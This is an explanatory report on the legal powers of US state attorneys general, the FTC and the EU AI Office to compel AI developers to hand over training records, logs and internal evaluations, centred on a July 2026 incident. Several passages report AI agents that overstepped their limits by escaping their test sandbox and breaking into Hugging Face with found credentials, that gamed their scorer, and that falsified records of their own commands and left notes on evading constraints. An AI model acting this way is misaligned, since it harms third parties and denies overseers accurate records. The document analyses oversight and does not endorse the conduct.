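# Compelling AI developers to hand over training records and internal evaluations: legal limits and effects on safety testing

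## What regulators ask AI developers to hand over

Public authorities in the United States and the European Union can order companies that develop AI models to hand over records of how they built and tested them. Lawyers call this compelled disclosure, meaning that the law penalizes a company for refusing. US authorities usually use a subpoena, a formal order to produce documents or testify that a court can enforce. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can send a request for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. A company can sometimes lawfully refuse by claiming a privilege, which is a legal right to withhold information it would otherwise have to produce. Lawyers and regulators disagree about how far these powers reach, and about whether using them leads developers to test less to avoid creating records that authorities could demand.

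In August 2026, the Attorney General of Alabama sent OpenAI such an order after one of the company's safety tests went wrong.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name a culprit. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability.

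The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, they got it from 8 July onwards by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with code packages. They found exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to compromise parts of the company's production infrastructure, and they downloaded four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model now on sale, carried out a smaller part.

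OpenAI's July post credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. The August report dates OpenAI's detection to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Both accounts can be true, but readers could not have worked out the order of events from the July post alone. The August report also disclosed an earlier warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.

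### The sixteen requests

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of evaluation that had led to the intrusion (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The letter is not legally binding by itself, but the signatories warned that a court might impose sanctions for lost evidence if they later sued.

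Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further on 20 August. Its Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to answer 16 requests by 14 September under consumer protection law (*Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation*, 2026). New York had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). Alabama's requests fall roughly into the following groups.

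| Type | Requests | What OpenAI must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the test and the intrusion | 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 | Everything on the intrusion, the testing behind it, its discovery, the safety measures and the unreleased model; enough documents to establish the harm to anyone |
| Written explanations | 3, 5 | A list of every network, account and device involved; a detailed description of the safety measures |
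| Staff | 1, 8, 9 | Names of everyone involved in the test; names of everyone who has raised a concern about any model testing; documents about those concerns |
| Other incidents | 11, 12, 15 | Records of other cases in which a model used found credentials or entered a system without permission |
| Notes by models | 13 | Any notes that a model left for later versions of itself, and OpenAI's response |
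| Testing in general | 14, 16 | Policies and oversight for safe evaluation, including concerns about their absence; all past and current evaluations of advanced hacking ability |

The definitions widen the requests. "Relating to" means relevant in any way, and "OpenAI" includes six legal entities and their employees and board members. None of the requests has a start date.

Request 8 is the most striking because, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out, it applies to any model test at any time. Even an engineer who once complained about an unrelated evaluation belongs on the list. The list would give investigators promising witnesses, but to produce it OpenAI has to compile a roster of its own internal critics. The Next Web concludes that the subpoena and the whistleblower passage in the August letter work together. That seems generous, because the protection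 appears only in the letter, which isn't binding.

Several requests take their wording from published accounts. Request 13 takes its description of the notes from Reuters, whose sources said that an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. Requests 7, 15 and 16 draw on OpenAI's July post. Request 16 covers every evaluation that prompts models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", which is how OpenAI described the test that went wrong. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it doesn't understand a category it described itself, but another developer might conclude that it is safer to publish less.

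### Privilege, redaction and trade secrets

Alabama lets OpenAI claim privilege, but OpenAI must list the type, date, subject, author and recipients of every document it withholds or redacts, and explain the basis for each claim. If only part of a document is privileged, OpenAI must give the state the rest.

The technical appendix is stricter. It allows OpenAI to redact documents on only two grounds. One is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. The other is work product, which is material someone prepares because they expect litigation. Whoever compiles the response must also swear before a notary that the company has withheld nothing except under a legal privilege.

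The document does not mention trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and Alabama does not promise to keep anything confidential. OpenAI would therefore have to hand over a description of its most valuable training method on the same terms as a routine email. If the company stores records in proprietary software, it must also supply "whatever keys and instructions are necessary" to read them. The law may still protect such material, but OpenAI would have to raise the point.

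The subpoena states no penalty either. Under *Discovery of Information* (2023), the section of the Code of Alabama that the demand relies on, the Attorney General must ask a court to order compliance if the recipient refuses "without lawful excuse". On 16 September, two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel named on the subpoena, said that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* that Alabama had not yet decided on further legal action.

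### What the records can show

By then OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident. A regulator might still want the underlying material, which falls into four kinds.

Training records are documents or data about how a developer made a model: datasets and their sources, settings, run logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI's report attributes part of the July behaviour to training. The prototype's agents had trained during a period when they had an improvised message board and unintended internet access. Readers have only the company's account of how much that mattered. According to The Decoder, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count them. METR also says that experiments which remove parts of the data would help establish what caused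 the behaviour. Request 7, for all materials relating to the unreleased model, most clearly covers these records.

Model logs are stored records of what a model received, produced and did, whether customers were using it or the developer was testing it. In this case, reading them changed the explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its July post that the agents wanted test solutions, and the attorneys general repeated in their letter that the aim was to steal an answer key. OpenAI then let outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents had found a way to generate the answers within hours and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated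 scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The same investigation shows that logs are not fully reliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands, always on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A state consumer-protection office would have the same volume to read.

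An internal evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that the developer runs or commissions. The term includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or behave harmfully. Published results usually leave out much of the set-up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without it, an outsider cannot judge how strongly the instructions pushed the agents. Alabama would get the prompt under request 2. It would get the rest of the series under request 16, which would let it check whether July was an exception.

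Staff communications, such as emails, chat messages and complaints, show who knew what and when. OpenAI has disclosed the 27 June decision to let the test run continue, and has said that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board at the time. Staff messages about that decision would show whether anybody objected. Staff communications may be the most valuable material in a deception case, because the state will want to compare what a company told the public with what its staff believed.

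### Five forms of compulsion

An authority seeking training records or internal evaluations can compel a developer to do quite different things, and the power to demand one does not automatically include the power to demand the others.

The simplest type of request is for existing documents, where the developer searches its files and hands over what it finds. Most of the 16 requests are of this type. Alabama's statute plainly allows it, since the statute covers "relevant papers, documents, and physical evidence".

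Requests 1, 3, 5 and 8 require OpenAI to write lists and descriptions that may not exist in any file, and the Alabama statute does not mention written answers. The West Virginia Code's *Investigations; powers and duties of Attorney General*, an antitrust provision, is more explicit and lets the state demand the description, custody and location of records as well as the records themselves. OpenAI therefore has a textual argument against these four requests. Alabama could presumably reply that it may put the same questions to a witness under oath, so written answers are just a more convenient way to get the same information.

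Testimony means answering an investigator's questions, including follow-ups, under oath. The D.C. Code's *Authority to issue subpoenas in investigation of consumer protection matters* (2010) lists it separately from documents and lets the District's Attorney General demand either or both. Alabama's subpoena opens with an order to "appear", but the only sworn statement it requires is the affidavit about the completeness of the search. The distinction between testimony and documents matters because an individual witness may have a right to stay silent that the company lacks.

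An authority could also order a developer to create new evidence by running more tests, for example by repeating ExploitGym with the safeguards switched on. Alabama does not demand this, and it had joined the other states in asking OpenAI to stop such tests until the company could show that it runs them safely.

Access to the model lets the authority or its experts run it and test it with their own prompts. METR argues that a thorough investigation needs this access because investigators should be able to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and logs contain only responses to earlier prompts. Read literally, request 7 might include the prototype's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But the appendix asks for page images at 300 dots per inch on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive, which gives no sign that anyone in Montgomery planned to run the model. OpenAI had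 deactivated and encrypted the prototype by 28 July, so the company would have to restore it before anyone could run it.

Public disclosure laws differ from all five because they make every developer they cover publish certain information, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, and the developer writes the text. Duties to report incidents to an authority are closely related. According to The Next Web, the ones in the EU AI Act that would cover a case like this one do not start until August 2027.

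Developers keep the most control when they share information voluntarily, as in the METR investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and could redact any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the engagement. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say they disclosed any important redactions. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. Still, they had the raw transcripts and published their findings before Alabama's deadline.

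## Powers to demand records and model access in the European Union

Until August 2026, European regulators also depended largely on what AI developers chose to share. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. These providers are the companies that develop and market models able to perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, spent that year in talks with them. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where the dialogues fall short.

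The European Union's powers to demand records and model access took effect on 2 August. Article 91 of the AI Act covers demands for information, Article 92 covers access to models, and Article 101 sets the fines for companies that refuse either.

### Requests for information

The European Commission's *Article 91*, part of an online edition of the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, gives the current wording of the first power. The Commission may send a request only to the provider of the model concerned. Article 91 gives it no power to question an engineer, a customer or an outside tester, and does not mention testimony under oath. The people who legally represent the company must answer for it. They can let lawyers send the reply, but the company stays responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the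 amended law, shows that the Act applies to any company placing general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI therefore cannot refuse a request on the ground that its headquarters are in San Francisco.

Before requesting information, the AI Office may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue". The request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must then supply the information. Before the deadline passes, it can ask for more time, but it must give reasons, and the Commission will consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

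The Commission can ask for two kinds of material, the first of which is the documentation that the Act already requires providers to write. Article 53 requires every provider to document how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the Union. The documentation would normally include a summary of red-teaming results for a model on sale in Europe.

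The other category is "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Raw model logs, records of training runs and staff messages would mostly belong to this category. Grammatically, the word "necessary" limits only this category, so a provider has little basis for arguing that the Commission does not need documents the law already requires it to keep.

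The Act does not define "necessary". The Commission has long had a similar power in competition cases, where the EU courts ask whether it could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the information would help it determine whether the company had broken the rules. If the courts apply the same test here, the Commission could easily justify a request for logs of a run in which a model escaped its test environment. It would find it much harder to justify a demand like Alabama's, for the name of everyone who has ever raised a concern about any model test.

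A request can also start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel acts through one of its members, with the agreement of at least a third of the members. The Commission may then ask for information that is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's work. The experts can therefore investigate a technical problem before anyone at the Commission suspects a particular breach.

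### Simple requests and binding decisions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, thought they were less simple than the title suggested.

The term "simple request" comes from EU competition law. Under that law, a company that ignores a simple request faces no fine, although the Commission can fine it for a false answer. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court.

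Unlike competition law, the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and requests made by decision. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for failing to comply with a request, even if the Commission has not first adopted a decision. However, the request has to warn only about the fines for bad answers, as a simple request does in competition law. A company that stayed silent could therefore argue that the Commission had never told it that silence was punishable.

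In practice the Commission seems to be following the competition model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. This describes how officials intend to proceed, but the text of the Act would probably let them move faster, so a provider that ignores the first request may not get a second.

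### The fines

Lawyers and commentators have given different figures for the fine for refusing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, put the maximum at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million for a provider that withholds information or denies access, and at 3% or €15 million for other breaches.

The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the same July 2026 edition, sets a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that breaks the Act's substantive rules, fails to comply with a request under Article 91, gives a misleading answer to one, or denies access under Article 92. The lower figures of 1% and €7.5 million are wrong, and probably come from Article 99, which applies them to companies that give false information to national authorities.

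If a provider refuses to hand over its evaluation results, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. With a 1% ceiling, it would have been €200 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The 3% limit is the higher of the two only when turnover exceeds €500 million.

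The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for withholding information as for other breaches, which on paper removes an incentive to stay silent that exists in competition law. There, the Commission can fine a cartel member up to 10% of turnover but only up to 1% for withholding information, so a guilty company may pay less by staying silent. Under the AI Act, the Commission must still consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, and it may well treat a late answer more leniently than a dangerous model. It also has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

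Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine, but each new request for information restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", which normally means a charge for each day that a company fails to comply, but it sets no rate for them and expressly authorises only fines.

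### Access to the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own tests rather than rely on the developer's records of its tests. According to Christoph, it may do so when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient or when the scientific panel has issued an alert about systemic risk. Here too, the AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue about the company's internal testing and safeguards.

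The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation always refers to a decision when it discusses access, so the doubt about simple requests does not arise. The decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, as well as a deadline. It can also set minimum levels of speed and capacity, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

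The regulation lists several forms of access. The right-hand column below gives examples of what an evaluator might do with each.

| Form of access | Possible use in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model | Repeat a harmful prompt thousands of times and count how often the model complies |
| Internal access | Test a version or setting that customers cannot use |
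| Source code | Check how the provider's safeguards and monitoring tools work |
| Model weights | Retrain the model slightly to see whether its safeguards come off |
| Hosting infrastructure | Look for ways out of the environment in which the model runs |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Pause an agent, alter its stored notes and watch what it does next |

The list is open-ended. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and beyond. The only limit on its depth is that it must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A provider could reasonably object if the Commission demanded the weights just to find out whether a chatbot gives medical advice. Its objection would be much weaker if the Commission wanted to know whether someone could strip the model's safeguards, because no outsider can test that thoroughly without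 the weights or something close to them.

The list does not include training datasets or the logs of training runs. The regulation requires access to all elements of the model that the evaluation needs, and a lawyer might try to stretch "elements" to cover these records, but Article 91 is the more natural way to obtain them. The two powers complement each other, since an evaluator who finds strange behaviour through access to the model can use Article 91 to ask where it came from.

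The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what its evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A company that could read the test prompts could train its model to pass them, or learn what the Commission suspects. But companies also use access logs to detect theft, and the Commission has been urging these same companies to protect their model weights better. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep a replacement log, so if weights leaked during an evaluation, both sides might struggle to prove how it happened.

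The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must check whether a candidate has had contracts with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the candidate and the provider share owners, managers or staff. Providers may object in writing if they doubt an expert's independence. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows why such a check matters, since METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The experts must also keep what they see confidential, under separate rules in the regulation.

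It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use all these powers. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff work on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Evaluating a model with access to its weights and infrastructure takes skilled engineers, and the AI Office will have to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

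The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar testing of advanced models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It cannot fine a company that declines, so the developer decides which models the institute examines and how thoroughly. Because the testing is voluntary, a developer has less reason to involve its lawyers and can share an unfinished model without first settling whether a statute applies to it. But the institute depends on developers' continued cooperation, and a developer with something to hide can offer less access. The EU was in much the same position until August, when complying with requests and providing access became mandatory, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had announced.

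### The requests of August 2026

The Commission has not named the companies that received its first requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, a number the Commission confirmed on 1 September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. AFP described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

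Most of the recipients were asked about copyright rather than dangerous models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, choosing developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The safety questions went to a smaller group, including some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

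In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators and what they do with the resulting recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. In October Virkkunen gave the scientific panel a fuller account of the first question. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. That bears on the July intrusion, but a provider could answer by describing its general practice, whereas Alabama demanded every document about one test.

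On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and the difficulty of monitoring new models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Five days later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

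In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. According to Uuk, it was still gathering information as of 24 November. An open letter from three civil society groups, with signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

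### Whether the Act covers internal tests

All the incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts some testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. The unreleased OpenAI prototype behind most of the July intrusion seems to fit both descriptions.

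Several lawyers think this settles the matter. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, quoted in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), was more cautious. He called the Act "product legislation", built around when a product reaches the market, and said that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

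The Commission has defended its position in two ways that do not quite match. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. On this view, much internal testing falls within the Act from the beginning. But an official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase" unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

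The lifecycle argument works well for a model that eventually reaches the market, because the duty to evaluate it would make little sense if it covered nothing the developer did before launch. The argument is much weaker for a prototype that is never released, because the Act applies to providers who place models on the market.

The Commission therefore has to argue that the prototype was placed on the market when it escaped, and the Act's text gives that argument little support. Affecting the market is not enough, because the Act defines placing on the market as supplying something for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a law about escapes, but it does not show that the Act covers them. The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt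 "testing in real world conditions". But the Act's definition of that phrase describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet.

According to Soares, the Commission has nevertheless acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable too, though similar incidents in future may not be. The Next Web, by contrast, states that the relevant reporting duties begin only in August 2027. The Commission and Herbosch are probably right about the date, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August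 2025, but their positions hold only if the exemption argument can be answered.

The exemption matters less for a demand for records, though, than the lawyers' comments suggest. OpenAI already sells general-purpose models in Europe, and the Commission may ask for whatever it needs to assess whether the company complies with the Act for those models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, took part in the July intrusion, so records of its behaviour are relevant to whether OpenAI has properly assessed the model's risks. If the company keeps its commercial models in the research network from which the agents escaped, the security of that network is also relevant. The August questions fit this approach, since a company can answer all of them by referring to models it already sells.

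OpenAI's case for refusing would be strongest if the Commission asked for the prototype's complete logs and training records. The Commission would then have to explain what these could reveal about a model on the market, such as shared training methods or safeguards that had failed in both models. If it could not show such a link, it could fine OpenAI for refusing only if the courts accepted the Commission's view that an escape brings a test within the Act.

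## Powers to demand records in the United States

US authorities mostly avoid the EU debate over whether the law covers internal tests, because their demands rest on consumer protection laws that do not mention AI and have no general exemption for research or testing. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it nationally, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general enforces.

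An investigator still has to show how a test relates to consumers. Under the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Deception is usually the easier ground for demanding internal evaluations. If a developer advertises that its model refuses to help hackers, but its own red-teaming found that the model often helps them, the results are evidence of deception. Unfairness fits the July intrusion better, since the victims were not necessarily OpenAI's customers and may never have read its safety claims.

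### The FTC's two tools

The FTC has two main ways to compel a developer to supply information. It can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), an order similar to a subpoena, under section 57b-1 of title 15 of the US Code. It can also require a special report, a set of written answers, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act.

| | Civil investigative demand | Special report |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Investigating a possible violation | Studying an industry, even without suspecting anyone |
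| What the FTC can require | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony | Written answers, under oath if the FTC chooses |
| Who must respond | Anyone who may have relevant material | People and companies whose business affects commerce |
| If the recipient refuses | The FTC can ask a court to order compliance | The same, plus a daily penalty that starts 30 days after a notice of default |

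The civil investigative demand statute defines documents to include logs, electronic files and data stored in any medium, so the FTC can use it to demand model logs, run logs and training datasets. The FTC could argue that it may also demand a copy of the model weights, since they are electronic files. But the statute does not let the FTC require working access to a model on the provider's own systems, as the EU can. If the FTC obtained the weights, it would have to find the hardware and engineers to run them.

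In September 2025, the FTC used the special report to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, how they test and monitor the effects of chatbot companions on children. A federal paperwork law generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more recipients, so the FTC usually chooses nine or fewer. The daily penalty for failing to file a report is small. Congress set it at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to roughly $700.

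A CID requires a Commission resolution authorising the investigation and a commissioner's signature. In November 2023 the Commission passed a resolution covering investigations of AI products for ten years, so its staff can seek a CID in such cases without a new resolution. The CID must describe the conduct under investigation, name the law that the conduct may have broken, and describe the documents demanded clearly enough for the recipient to identify them.

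After the FTC serves a civil investigative demand (CID), the recipient must discuss any objections with the agency's staff. They may agree that the demand will cover a shorter period or fewer employees' files. If the recipient still objects, it can petition the Commission to narrow or quash (cancel) the demand. The petition is due within 20 days of service or by the deadline in the CID, whichever comes first, although staff can allow more time. The recipient must still comply with any part it does not contest.

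The Commission decides these petitions itself, seldom grants them, and puts them on the public record after removing confidential material. A developer preparing to sell shares might therefore prefer to negotiate privately rather than publish its reasons for withholding safety records.

If the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce the CID. The company can repeat its objections there, and it can be punished for contempt if it disobeys the court's order. Unlike the European Commission, the FTC cannot itself fine a company for withholding information, so delay is much less expensive for an American developer, at least until a judge rules against it.

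### State subpoenas

State attorneys general follow similar steps, although the details vary. They can usually serve an investigative subpoena without a judge's approval, and they negotiate with the recipient before going to court.

In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when investigating persistent fraud or illegality in business. To challenge a subpoena, a recipient must first ask the attorney general to withdraw or change it, and can then ask a state court to quash it. If the recipient ignores it, the attorney general can ask the court to compel compliance. The penalty for ignoring the subpoena is at most $50 plus any damages the refusal causes, so a large company has more to fear from the court order.

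California's Government Code lets the attorney general demand documents, testimony and written answers. If a company refuses, the attorney general can petition the superior court, which orders the company to explain its refusal. If the court finds that the attorney general issued the subpoena properly, it orders the company to comply and can treat any further refusal as contempt. California also has a practical advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. A court in Alabama might first have to decide whether it has authority over them.

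States often investigate together, and one state serves a subpoena for the group. This spares the company dozens of overlapping demands, but any state in the group can still act alone, as Alabama did in August. Knowles reported that Katherine Robertson, who leads Alabama's investigation, described the tools of a state attorney general as "a lot more agile" than policymaking in Congress.

### The demands of 2026

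New York served its subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June, a month before the intrusion. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that the subpoena sought documents on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, its handling of consumer and health data, children and older people, "deep learning models" and internal company policies. The reference to models could include training records and internal evaluations, but the report's description comes from one anonymous source and lists only the topics. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* adds that Colorado is among the states leading the investigation with New York. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general.

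California's demand concerns the intrusion more directly. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena is part of an investigation into incidents caused by the company's models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the state wants more information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations because of misbehaviour by its models.

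Bonta said that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release. He did not name the law behind this responsibility in his statement, and he will need one if he sues. To demand the records, he needs only a lawful investigation to which they are relevant.

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

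Officials have given different dates for the start of the investigation. Constantin (2026) collected their accounts on 30 September in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. One senior official told the *New York Post* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened it "a few weeks ago", but the *Post* also reported that he opened it before the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson told CBS News that it began in the summer. If it began before the incident, the FTC was probably looking at something broader than escaped agents, which would help explain its interest in marketing and privacy.

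The FTC is also interested in METR, the non-profit that examined the July intrusion. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as a subject of the investigation alongside the developers. Constantin, citing CBS News, says only that the FTC plans to request information from it. As of 26 October, the FTC had not confirmed a demand to METR, although it said it would send demands to more organisations.

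The FTC can send METR a civil investigative demand without suspecting it of wrongdoing. The statute covers anyone who may hold relevant material, and its definition of a person includes non-profit groups. Suing METR would be harder, because the FTC Act generally covers only corporations that operate for their own or their members' profit. METR is more useful as a source, since its notes and drafts might show what OpenAI removed from the published report, and its correspondence might show what OpenAI staff told it privately. Duball, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of the three employees said they had been OpenAI's point of contact for METR.

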